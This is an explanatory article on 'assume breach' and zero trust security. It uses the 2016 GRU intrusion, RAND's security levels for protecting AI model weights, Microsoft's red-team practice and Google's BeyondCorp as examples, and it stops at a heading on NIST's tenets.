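# Assume breach: planning for compromised networks and for stolen AI models

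## How intruders move through a network, and what a model's weights are

"Assume breach" is the cybersecurity practice of designing and running a computer system as though an attacker were already inside it. Defenders still try to keep attackers out, but they put much of their effort into limiting how far an intruder can get from the first machine, how long the intrusion goes unnoticed, and how much data can leave. The practice developed in corporate and government networks. It matters to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop models at or near the most capable level of the day, because their most valuable asset is a file that an intruder could copy.

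Defenders can still find an intruder in the network and remove them, perhaps before they reach anything important. But if an intruder has already copied the file containing a model's weights, somebody else has a working model, and cleaning up the network won't take it back. "Assume theft" here means planning as though an adversary has copied the file or soon will. Planning for either situation requires some background on how intrusions unfold and what the file contains.

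### One intrusion, from password to theft

In the spring of 2016, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into the networks of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which supports Democratic candidates for the US House of Representatives, and the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party. US prosecutors reconstructed the operation almost day by day in the indictment of twelve officers, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), and in the U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 report on Russian interference in the election. An indictment is an accusation, and the two documents do not corroborate each other independently because the same special counsel's office produced both. Still, their account of how such an operation runs is unusually complete.

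The intrusion began on 6 April, when a DCCC employee received a phishing email that appeared to come from a trusted source, clicked the link in it and typed in her password. By 12 April the officers had logged in to the DCCC network as her. They did not have to break any software, because they had a valid name and password.

A stolen login works only until its owner changes the password, so the officers used it to install a program called X-Agent, which recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and kept a way in open. They eventually put it on at least ten DCCC computers. On 14 April they watched the first employee's machine for eight hours and collected the passwords she typed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, further thefts of this kind gave them the credentials of IT administrators with unrestricted access to the system. With each new credential they could reach more machines,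 and in the end they compromised about 29 DCCC computers. Security staff call this spread from the first machine or account to others "lateral movement".

On 18 April the officers entered a second organisation's network, the DNC's, using a login that X-Agent had captured from a DCCC employee with permission to use both networks. A virtual private network (VPN), which lets a distant computer work as if it were plugged in to a private network, connected the two because a few DCCC employees needed certain DNC databases. The officers used this connection to reach more than thirty DNC computers, including the mail server and the shared file server.

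The officers found valuable data by searching one DCCC machine for files containing words such as "hillary", "cruz" and "trump", and they copied whole folders. The next step was exfiltration, which means copying data out of the defender's systems. They compressed the documents with a publicly available tool and sent them through an encrypted connection to computers they had rented, one of them in Illinois. They appear to have taken more than 70 gigabytes from a single DCCC file server. In late May they took thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server. They also routed X-Agent's traffic through a relay abroad to hide its destination, and deleted logs.

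Both organisations realised in or around May that they had intruders, so the dwell time, the gap between entry and detection, was about a month. They hired a security company, which started shutting the officers out in June. On 20 June the officers spent more than seven hours trying unsuccessfully to reconnect to X-Agent at the DCCC. But a Linux version of X-Agent stayed on the DNC network until October. In September the officers also got into DNC systems at a cloud provider, made copies with the provider's backup function, and moved them to accounts they controlled. Shutting the officers out also could not recover the documents they had already taken, which the GRU had begun to publish in June.

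### Why one stolen password defeats a perimeter

The older way to defend a network is to guard its edge, which is called perimeter defence. A firewall, a filter between the network and the internet, blocks outside connections except through approved entrances, where employees log in with a password. Once inside, employees face far fewer checks, because machines on the network accept many requests based on their coming from inside it. Organisations like this approach because one boundary is easier to watch than a thousand machines.

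A company has to keep entrances to its network open for its staff, and the system at the entrance recognises an employee only by what she presents, such as a password. Anyone who presents the same password gets the same access, and every internal machine that relies on the check at the entrance accepts the intruder too. Some internal machines usually require further passwords, as they did at the DCCC, but an intruder who controls an employee's computer can record those as she types them. The VPN then let the officers reach the DNC's network over a connection its defences allowed, so they did not need to break in from the open internet.

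The first account an intruder takes over need not be important. In January 2024 Microsoft discovered that a Russian state-sponsored group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had entered its systems by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the group got into an old test account that was outside the company's working systems and lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, on top of the password). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reported that the group used that account's permissions to reach the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders.

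Multifactor authentication would have made that guess much less useful. But passwords are only one way in, and no longer the most common. Attackers first got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), compared with 16% for phishing and 13% for the abuse of credentials, which had led the year before. A flaw in an exposed program can let an intruder in even if no employee makes a mistake. Verizon also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, and that the median full repair took 43 days. A company that depends on its perimeter has to secure every way in, including those it does not yet know about.

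### What a model's weights are

To run a large language model, a program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with billions of stored numbers, and predicts the next fragment of text. It then repeats the process for the fragment after that. The stored numbers, called weights or parameters, contain what the model has learned. They start out more or less random, and training repeatedly adjusts them by tiny amounts until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers.

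The size of the file follows from simple multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A common format stores each number in two bytes (16 binary digits). A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up two terabytes. Storing each number in one byte halves the file size but loses some precision. Labs seldom publish parameter counts for their best models, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, put frontier models in the range of terabytes. Much of the later discussion of this problem builds on that study.

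Two terabytes is nearly thirty times what the GRU took from the DCCC's file server, but it still fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection that carries one gigabit per second would move it in about four and a half hours, and one ten times faster would take under half an hour. RAND counts the size as a help to the defender, since so large a transfer is easier to notice or prevent. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls the copying trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. These views are compatible because the file is big enough for a cap on outgoing data (an egress limit) to matter a great deal, but its size protects very little without one.

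A lab can't keep its weights locked away permanently, because computers need them to do anything with the model. RAND lists five settings in which a lab must protect them: training, research on trained models, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. An intruder moving laterally might reach a machine that handles the weights in any of these settings.

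A copy of a model's weights has the same capabilities as the original, because the same numbers in the same calculation behave the same way on anyone's machines. The thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. They still need suitable hardware and the model's architecture, the plan of which numbers multiply which, though RAND thinks they might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the theft of a training method, which may be worth more over several generations of models, but only to somebody with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Someone with a stolen weight file can immediately run the model or train it further without doing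 any research.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the controls the lab places on its customers. Customers of a hosted model never have access to the weights. They send requests to the lab's servers, where other software can check the account, screen the question and the answer, keep a record, limit the number of requests and cut the customer off. That software is separate from the model and runs on machines the lab controls, so it doesn't come with the stolen copy. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, similarly notes that when developers publish a model's weights openly, people who run the model on their own computers are harder to monitor than people who reach it through a developer's website or programming interface.

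One kind of safeguard is copied along with the weights. If a lab has trained a model to refuse certain requests, the copy will also tend to refuse them. But further training can weaken or remove this tendency, and whoever holds the copy can do that training in private, with as many attempts as they like.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a lab should protect its model's weights depends on who might try to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each giving the protection a system needs against the matching category. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed these levels WSL1 to WSL5, with a W for weights, to distinguish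 them from a parallel scale for research secrets.

| Level | Attack it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has less money and skill but real access |
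| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions (OC4) | 100 people of varied professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

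The categories describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two rows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, repeating the 2024 definitions, say that the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. RAND is more cautious about defending against OC5 operations, which are those of the top-tier state attacker. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 attacks, but only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system thwarts most OC5 attacks.

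Each level's list of measures includes everything on the lists for lower levels. To draw up the lists, RAND identified 38 ways of getting at weights and asked its experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only basic security. A defence generally first appears at the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method it blocks. For example, the chance of succeeding by placing an agent among a company's job applicants first exceeds 20% at OC4.

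The same experts gave even an amateur a 40 to 60% chance of succeeding with social engineering, which means tricking people and includes phishing, and gave a criminal syndicate more than 80%. They also gave the syndicate more than 80% for widening its access once inside. The GRU officers used these two techniques to get from one email to a file server, and neither requires a state's backing. The estimates are rounded judgements from 2024 about a poorly defended target, so they are weak evidence about a lab with strong internal controls.

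RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, the kind run by a top-tier state attacker. Where a given lab stands on the scale is a separate dispute.

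## Assume breach: what the doctrine says and how Microsoft practised it

Assume breach is a rule for planning. A company can follow it while thinking that its network is probably clean at the moment, just as it can install fire doors without believing that its building is on fire.

Microsoft calls assume breach a mindset that should guide spending, design and daily security work. Its definition treats applications, services, identities and networks, including the company's own, as "insecure and already compromised". Engineers can apply it by taking one component at a time, supposing that an attacker controls it, and working out what the attacker could do next. If they assumed that everything was compromised at once, they would have nothing left to defend with, because the intruder would also control the alarms.

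### What an attacker could do with one account

Microsoft's *Security in DevOps*, a guide for teams that both write and run software, gives the example of a developer whose login an attacker has stolen. The damage depends on the account's permissions. The guide also recommends controls, which roughly match those permissions as follows ("production" means the live systems that customers use).

| What the account can do | What the attacker does with it | A control that limits the damage |
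|---|---|---|
| Send email | Phishes colleagues from a trusted address | Two-factor login, so that a phished password isn't enough |
| Log on to other machines | Collects the passwords on each one and repeats | No local administrator accounts |
| Change source code or the build process | Inserts malicious code into the product | Strict limits on who can touch the build system |
| Reach a test environment | Attacks production systems that depend on it | Production systems that trust nothing in the test environment |
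| Reach production | Almost anything | Few people with production access |

The control in the second row makes it harder for intruders to collect passwords. A widely used tool called mimikatz can extract passwords from a Windows computer's memory, but only if the person running it has administrative or similar rights on that computer. If an ordinary employee's account lacks those rights, an intruder who steals it can collect fewer other logins.

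*Putting Security into DevSecOps* (2021) turns the same reasoning into rules for Microsoft's own staff. Nobody has a permanent administrator account or direct access to production. Engineers get extra permissions only when a task requires them, and must use them from a specially secured computer. These rules would not stop an employee from typing her password into a fake page, but a thief could do much less with it. Zero trust, an architecture that checks every request wherever on the network it comes from, applies the same principle more thoroughly.

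Supporters of the practice often also predict a breach. Microsoft's guide quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and of the US signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), who tells clients that "you almost certainly are penetrated". Shinder, in *Lessons Learned*, a post for users of Microsoft's cloud, recommends assuming that a breach is "extant or imminent". That may well be true of large organisations, but the rule can be worth following even if it isn't. Suppose an internal control costs $2 million a year and would reduce the damage from a serious intrusion by $50 million. It pays for itself if the chance of such an intrusion is above 4% a year.

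### Earlier versions of the idea

Engineers have long built systems that keep working when a part fails, for instance by keeping the same file on two disks. In the 1980s some researchers began to treat a successful break-in as another kind of failure to plan for. Joni Fraga and David Powell published a design for a fault- and intrusion-tolerant file system in 1985, and Powell and others at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, later developed a technique called fragmentation, redundancy and scattering. The system cuts a confidential file into fragments, none of which reveals anything significant by itself. It stores each fragment at more than one site and keeps only a few unrelated fragments at any site. An intruder at one site gets nothing useful, and if the intruder destroys the fragments there, the owner can rebuild the file from the copies elsewhere.

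Blain and Deswarte, two researchers at the same laboratory, applied the technique to the server that handles a system's security. They spread the server across several sites so that intrusions at fewer than a set number of sites would not affect the security of the whole. For example, if three of five sites had to approve each request for access, an intruder who controlled two of them still couldn't let anybody in.

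Designers can't treat intrusions exactly like accidental hardware failures. Deswarte and Powell, in *Intrusion Tolerance for Internet Applications*, call intrusions "very special faults" and argue that designers have to choose their techniques accordingly. Two disks seldom fail on the same day by chance, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one server can use it on every identical server within minutes. Keeping extra copies of a whole file protects against loss but also makes the file easier to steal, which is why the Toulouse technique cuts the file up before copying it.

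In the late 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University extended this thinking to entire networked organisations. They defined "survivability" as a system's ability to fulfil its mission on time despite attacks, failures or accidents. A survivable system had to resist intrusions, recognise their effects, and recover its services after one succeeded. The researchers had in mind large networks with no central control, where nobody could impose a single security policy on everyone connected.

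The NSA brought the idea to a wider public. Debora Plunkett ran the agency's directorate responsible for protecting the US government's most sensitive networks. On 16 December 2010, eWeek reported, she told a cybersecurity forum that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". The most sophisticated adversaries, she said, would go unnoticed. According to Fox News, she added that the agency had to assume no component of its systems was safe, and that it was developing sensors to detect threats inside its infrastructure.

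At the same forum, Mike McConnell, a former director of the NSA, said an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that every one of consequence had been penetrated by some adversary. This finding came without published evidence, and an engineer could doubt it and still accept Plunkett's rule, which was about how to build systems.

The remarks got attention partly because WikiLeaks had begun publishing some 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Officials suspected a soldier of leaking them, and stronger perimeter defences would not have stopped someone already inside. But security specialists had heard the advice before. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, wrote the next day that the statement "wasn't exactly a revelation", because good security already had several layers and allowed for breaches.

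### Microsoft's red and blue teams

Microsoft dates its own Assume Breach strategy to 2009, a year before Plunkett spoke. It says no breach of its cloud services prompted the change. *Red vs. Blue*, a Microsoft promotional feature about its security staff, says the reason was that many organisations did not know attackers had broken in, often for several months. If victims can go that long without noticing, a company can't infer much from never having found an intruder. *Security in DevOps* warns managers to expect the argument "We've never been breached" and suggests asking whoever makes it how they would know.

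Microsoft calls the older approach "prevent breach". It covers work done mostly before software goes live, such as listing possible attacks, reviewing the code and testing it for flaws. Assume breach adds central monitoring of running systems, war games, and practice attacks on the live service. John Walton, who managed security for Office 365, Microsoft's hosted email and office software, explained the change at a conference in Sydney. According to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, he said his group had been spending most of its money on prevention when he realised he needed to think about how to respond.

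Outsiders learned the details some years later. On 11 November 2014, Microsoft's *Red Teaming* acknowledged that most customers had been unaware of the practice and announced a white paper about it. Shinder's *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* announced a new edition in February 2016.

Two teams of employees carry out the strategy. The red team attacks Microsoft's systems with real attackers' methods, and the blue team detects and responds to the attacks. Office 365 and Azure, the company's cloud computing service, each have their own full-time teams. The red team has also built a tool that automatically repeats a library of known attacks in certain environments, so that the blue team can test its alarms more often than manual attacks would allow.

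Walton's group began with tabletop exercises, in which staff from across the business talk through an imaginary attack. These discussions can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they can't test whether an alarm would go off. So the red team moved on to attacking the live production systems, without warning the people who build and operate them. A separate test copy might lack the forgotten accounts and configuration mistakes that build up in a system people use every day, and operators who expect an attack will watch their screens more closely than usual.

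Attacking a service that customers depend on is risky, so Microsoft sets rules for its red team. The team must not touch customers' data, interrupt the service, deliberately destroy anything or significantly weaken existing protections. It must safeguard any passwords and flaws it discovers. When it practises stealing data, it takes Microsoft's own internal files or fake ones. The team's members are also a risk, because Microsoft is paying skilled people to break into its systems. Walton said that his group checks the members' backgrounds and records everything they do.

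Microsoft measures how long its red team takes to compromise a first asset and to reach "full compromise". Full compromise could mean obtaining domain administrator rights, which give control over the accounts and machines in a Windows network. Walton's group calls its version "mean time to pwnage", from hackers' slang for taking control. Microsoft also measures the blue team's mean time to detection and mean time to recovery, which the team tries to shorten. Walton considers a recovery that takes months or years a failure, and wants it to take hours, or days at most.

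These times are most informative together. To protect a particular asset, the blue team has to win a race:

time to detect + time to contain < time to reach the asset

Suppose the red team needs ten hours to reach a customer database. A blue team that notices the attackers after six hours and needs three more to shut them out stops them with an hour to spare. If it notices after eight hours, the attackers reach the database first. An internal barrier that delays the attackers by two hours is as useful as detecting them two hours sooner. In the DCCC and DNC breaches, the Russian officers reached the DNC's network within two weeks, well before either organisation noticed them, so even instant containment after detection would have come too late.

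It is harder to say how often Microsoft's blue team wins, because *Red vs. Blue* and the iTnews report describe the measurements but give no results. *Security in DevOps* tells other companies to expect their defenders to lose repeatedly at first and win consistently later. This is plausible, but the guide gives no figures to support it.

### One exercise, from entry to debrief

In *Red vs. Blue*, Travis Rhodes and Matt Swann, who led the Office 365 red and blue teams, described the usual course of an exercise. Walton's talk in Sydney adds how it ends.

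Rhodes's team begins by looking for a way in. It might steal someone's credentials, send a tailored phishing email to an employee who operates the service, or act as a malicious insider. In a company's first few exercises, simple methods tend to be enough, such as finding a badly protected password.

Once in, the attackers plant back doors so that they can return, and they gather as many passwords as possible. They can also use hashes, the scrambled versions of passwords that Windows computers keep. In a "pass the hash" attack, an intruder gets into another machine by presenting the hash, without learning the password. The attackers keep moving laterally and covering their tracks until they have domain administrator rights or the data they came for.

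Hundreds of thousands of machines send records of logins, program starts and network activity to a central store. Swann uses machine learning to build a statistical model of what his accounts and servers normally do, then looks for events that haven't happened before and don't seem to be happening anywhere else. Microsoft's size helps, because one server that behaves oddly stands out among thousands that do the same job.

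An alert may wake the responders in the middle of the night. They decide whether it deserves investigation, gather evidence to work out how far the intruder has got, and agree on a plan for removing the intruder before they act. Walton explained that a slow or clumsy response is dangerous because attackers notice it and may leave and come back later, or plant back doors everywhere. The blue team doesn't yet know whether it is facing colleagues or criminals, and it treats the attack as real until it finds out. If it notices nothing within a set time, the red team triggers a response so that the defenders still practise responding.

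At the end, the red team hands over a list of what it attacked and the blue team a list of what it found. Walton looks first at the difference between them. If the red team took over twelve machines and the blue team found nine, a real intruder would still have controlled three after the clean-up, much as the GRU's program outlasted the first clean-up at the DNC. Walton then checks how long the blue team took to detect the attack, contain it, repair the damage and identify the original way in.

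Microsoft recommends putting every weakness on a list of repairs with deadlines and reporting the lessons to the entire organisation. The report should not name anyone who fell for a phishing email, because people who are embarrassed in front of their colleagues may be slower to report the next suspicious message. Quick reports are one way to shorten the time to detection.

In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *The Art and Science of Microsoft's Red Team* (2025), Craig Nelson, who leads the company's red team, recalled an operation from many years ago code-named Crashers. The team needed to get into a Microsoft building to reach another target. They took over the camera systems, studied how the building worked, and prepared an attack on the heavily isolated system that supported the building. They also rehearsed with the same model of biometric reader used at the entrance.

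On the day, a member of the red team put her hand on the reader and the guard's screen showed an error, because the data her colleagues had planted didn't work as they expected. The guard assumed the equipment was faulty and let her in through an emergency side door. A few hours later, engineers investigated the malfunctioning application, concluded that an intruder had tampered with it, and worked out what had happened. Microsoft then changed parts of its physical security, including its connection to the company's identity system.

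After months of technical preparation had failed, the attack succeeded because a guard wanted to be helpful. A review of the software alone would probably not have found that weakness. The engineers detected the intrusion only after the intruder had been inside for hours. Nelson says he regards being caught as good news because it means a defence worked, though he still gives his team incentives to avoid detection.

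### The Green Team

An exercise ends with a list of specific faults, but fixing only those leaves similar faults elsewhere. Nelson says that a weakness in one system usually exists in many other places, which can mean an enormous number of them in a cloud service. He recommends asking "why?" five times in a row, a method he credits to Amazon, to trace the flaw the attackers used back to the decision or habit that produced it. The cause may be, for example, that nobody clearly owned the system.

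In 2016 Microsoft gave this work to a third group, the Green Team. The team studies the red and blue teams' findings, looks for the faults that keep enabling breaches, and tries to remove each kind of fault across all of Azure.

Microsoft's example is passwords in source code. A program often has to prove its identity to another program, such as a database, and the easiest way to set this up is to write the password into the code. Anyone who can read the code can then use the password. Red teams, like real attackers, look for such passwords and use them to get into systems or move between them.

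Microsoft already required developers to store credentials in a protected vault, which restricts and records access to them. But a program has to identify itself to the vault before it can fetch anything, so developers had to create another credential and write code to use it. The Green Team concluded that this extra credential was the root of the problem. It helped produce a library that uses the developer's own login during development and switches automatically to an identity managed by the cloud platform once the program is running there. Developers no longer have an extra credential that they could accidentally expose, and the safe method is also the easier one.

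Developers downloaded the library more than a million times in a year. The download count doesn't measure how many passwords they removed from code or how many intrusions failed as a result. Still, the example shows that an exercise that assumes an intruder can lead to better prevention. Microsoft's *MORSE security team takes proactive approach to finding bugs* describes how the company has since combined attack, defence and repair in one group, MORSE.

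### Defence in depth and resilience

People often use "assume breach" interchangeably with two older terms. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. Microsoft recommends it as part of assuming breach, because every boundary slows intruders down and gives defenders another chance to catch them. If an intruder has to cross four boundaries and each has a 30% chance of detecting them, the chance of crossing all four unnoticed is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

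That calculation only works if the boundaries are independent. A single administrator's password might let an intruder through all four, and a company could fail to notice this. Somebody who assumes breach starts with the stolen password and checks which layers it opens. John Lambert, a security specialist at Microsoft, says, "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." In The BlueHat Podcast's *Craig Nelson on Simulating Attacks with Microsoft's Red Team* (2024), Nelson said that his team builds such a graph of Azure, a map of how its parts connect, and searches it for paths to valuable targets. Assuming breach is therefore partly a way to test whether the layers are independent. In a well-designed system, assume breach and defence in depth lead to much the same controls, as Rash had already suggested in 2010.

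Resilience, like survivability, is the ability to keep providing a service through attacks and accidents and to restore it afterwards. A company that assumes breach needs some resilience, because responders may have to disconnect machines in the middle of an attack. But a system can be resilient while an intruder copies every file on it, since a thief who wants to go unnoticed has no reason to interrupt the service. Plunkett described the NSA's task as preserving the availability and integrity of its systems, meaning that they keep running and nobody alters them, but copying a file harms neither. An organisation whose main worry is theft has to measure how far an intruder can get and what they can take out, as well as how fast the service comes back.

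### Whether it excuses weak prevention

Some advocates of the doctrine have made it sound like giving up on prevention. In Sydney, Walton said, "We're assuming breach, so we're not trying to prevent it." A manager looking to save money could take this as permission to neglect software updates and employee training, reasoning that attackers will get in anyway.

Walton described exercises meant to slow attackers down and speed up the response, and he named rapid installation of software fixes among the investments worth making. Microsoft's other accounts are clearer that prevention is still needed. *Red vs. Blue* describes red teaming as complementary to prevention and "not a replacement" for it. *Security in DevOps* tells teams to find and fix what they can through code review and automated analysis before they hold their first war game. The post in which Shinder recommends assuming a breach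 also tells customers to keep doing what they have done for decades to make entry harder.

Nelson goes furthest, although his job is to run the attacks. On The BlueHat Podcast he warned against focusing too much on red teams, because by the time one finds a flaw "it could be too late". The flaw is then in a live system, where a real attacker may already have found it, and fixing it costs much more than it would have at the design stage. He compared the red team to a bank robber testing a finished bank, when other people should have checked the vault plans before construction. He said it is "impossible to win in this game" without security work at the design stage.

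There is also a simple reason why good detection can't make prevention unnecessary:

thefts per year = break-ins per year × share of break-ins that reach the target

If a company has ten break-ins a year and one in ten reaches the target, it can expect one theft a year. Halving either the number of break-ins or the share that reach the target halves the thefts. If the company neglects prevention and break-ins double, it has to halve that share to keep thefts at one a year. That will probably be harder than before, because the same responders now have twice as many intruders to chase.

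The objection is stronger when applied to budgets. In 2016 Shinder suggested that customers consider devoting more of their resources to detection and response "versus trying to prevent attacks", and a company with a fixed security budget can only do that by spending less on prevention. Neither Shinder nor Walton says how much to shift. A company's intention to keep both is also weak evidence that it does so in practice. Microsoft, for example, lacked multifactor authentication, one of the most basic preventive measures, on the account that Midnight Blizzard later used to break in.

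A company's own exercises can help it decide how to divide spending between keeping attackers out and detecting and containing those who get in. If the red team keeps getting in through passwords left in code, the company should probably spend its money next on removing them. If the team struggles to get in but then moves around the network unnoticed for weeks, the company should spend the money on monitoring and internal barriers.

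## Zero trust: an architecture that trusts no network location

In a zero trust architecture, the barriers inside a company's network check who is making each request, from which machine and for what. A request from inside the office gets no extra trust. The security managers who first argued for this did so because their network perimeters didn't reliably keep attackers out and also got in the way of business.

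### The Jericho Forum's case against the perimeter

People have doubted firewalls for about as long as firewalls have existed. In 1990 Bill Cheswick, who had set up the machine that controlled access between AT&T's private network and the early internet, wrote that it made "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces the same worry through the following decade. A 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board recorded the concern that firewalls encouraged lax security behind them.

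In 2003 a group of senior security managers, based largely in the UK, founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell. The founders worked for companies such as Royal Mail, BP, Standard Chartered Bank and the chemicals company ICI. They called their programme "de-perimeterisation".

One of their arguments was that the perimeter already let too much through. Paul Simmonds, a founder, recalled that AstraZeneca had 137,000 active network addresses inside its perimeter in the 1990s, and a firewall with about 2,500 rules. Nobody had documented the rules, and he didn't know what they were for. "Your border is actually a sieve," he told an interviewer in 2004. It kept out amateurs and crude attacks, but little else.

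It was also getting harder to say who was inside. Oil companies took in data from the firms that surveyed their fields and maintained their rigs, and their own employees often worked on other companies' premises. In *Visioning White Paper*, which set out the Forum's programme, Bleech (2005) complained that existing security products assumed that an organisation owned the infrastructure it used and that every individual belonged to an organisation. Outsourcing and home working made both assumptions false.

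The perimeter also cost money. Paul Dorey, another founder, pointed out that a company opening in a new country could start work over the internet the next day, but might wait a year for a private link to headquarters.

The Forum took its idea of what to protect instead from cash machines. In 2001 Jon Measham, a researcher at Royal Mail, wrote about machines with booby-trapped canisters that stain the banknotes with ink during a robbery. The bank still loses the notes, but the thief gets nothing of value, so the machine needs less armour and the bank can put it in more places. The Forum concluded that defenders should work out what makes each asset valuable, and to whom, and protect it accordingly. Simmonds talked of shrinking the perimeter until it surrounded a single thing.

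The Jericho Forum (2007) published eleven "commandments", ending with the claim that de-perimeterisation "has happened, is happening, and is inevitable". Securosis, a security research firm, thought the idea was silly, because the perimeter was changing but clearly not disappearing, and found most of the commandments obvious. Securosis was right about firewalls, which companies still use, and even Simmonds granted that a sieve catches something. But a company can keep its firewall and still accept the Forum's more useful point, that being inside the network should not be enough to get access. In October 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for the standards body The Open Group, announced that the Forum had done its job and would close.

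### Kindervag's "chewy center"

The name that lasted, "zero trust," came from John Kindervag, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Forrester. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates the concept to 2009. Kindervag (2010) set it out that September in *No More Chewy Centers*, three months before the NSA's Debora Plunkett told her audience to assume that adversaries would get in.

His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus in 1999 and 2000. Cummings had access to its clients' passwords and subscription codes, and a criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. He set up a laptop that let his partners download reports automatically, and they carried on for about two years after he left. They stole some 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. The bureaus never noticed the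 fraud, which Ford's credit company found in 2002 while checking its bills.

The thieves were using valid codes, so a stronger firewall would have made no difference. But somebody could have cancelled the codes when Cummings left, or asked why one customer was suddenly requesting so many reports.

Kindervag observed that nearly every firewall came with one socket labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", and argued that both should say "untrusted". Trust, he wrote, is something people extend to people. A packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) contains only claims about its sender, such as an address, and an intruder can forge or copy those. He drew three rules from this:

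- Secure every connection in the same way, including those between two machines in the same building.
- Give people only the access their jobs require, which security staff call "least privilege", and enforce it strictly.
- Inspect and log all traffic, internal traffic included.

Spencer and Pizio find little in the paper that was new to anyone who had followed the Jericho Forum, which Kindervag credited in a footnote. The US Defense Department had also been working on Black Core, a similar design that encrypted data all the way from sender to recipient. Kindervag's contribution was a phrase that suppliers could use to sell products. This has made the term less precise, since a company can buy a product labelled "zero trust" and leave the rest of its network as it was.

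### Google's BeyondCorp

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its corporate network. The intruders stole intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). Security specialists call the campaign Operation Aurora.

Google then rebuilt its internal network on a design called BeyondCorp. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, BeyondCorp's web page about the design, says that the project began in response to Aurora, and SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that Google made the connection. However, *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) explains the change from inside the company without mentioning Aurora. By 2011, it says, more employees were working from home or on phones, for which a VPN was awkward. It adds that contractors worked in the offices but needed only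 a few systems, some corporate services had moved to outside clouds, and people regularly carried infected laptops into the offices. Aurora probably added urgency to a change that Google had several other reasons to make.

*BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) described how Google took the basic step of no longer requiring a privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. An employee in the office and one in a café would go through the same checks.

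Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, explained how the checks work. Every application has a minimum "trust tier", and a program called the Trust Inferer continually works out the highest tier that each device qualifies for. Put simply:

access = the user has permission, and the device's tier ≥ the application's minimum tier

Google (2019) later said it started with four tiers because more would have allowed finer rules but confused the people who had to write them. A laptop that has missed minor updates might drop to a middle tier and lose access to certain applications. One that lacks a critical update, or whose antivirus software reports an infection, may be able to reach only the service that repairs it. A laptop that an employee has reported stolen gets no access.

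All this depends on knowing what every device is and what state it is in. Google's inventory took in about three million changes a day from more than 15 sources, which identified machines differently. One might record a laptop's serial number, another the serial number of its hard drive. Repair staff swapped parts between machines, and people made typing errors when they registered new machines. Such a mistake could lock an employee out of her work.

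Google gave each device a digital certificate, a cryptographic proof of identity, but the certificate alone wasn't enough to gain access. If a thief copied it to another machine, the system would detect the mismatched hardware and lower the tier.

To avoid disrupting employees, the engineers first copied the old network's rules into the new system. They then simulated the stricter rules on real traffic to see what would break, and found services still running that the company had supposedly shut down. Where an application couldn't yet comply, they allowed an exception with a named owner and an expiry date. According to Tishbi and colleagues, getting most of the basics in place took several years.

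### NIST's seven tenets

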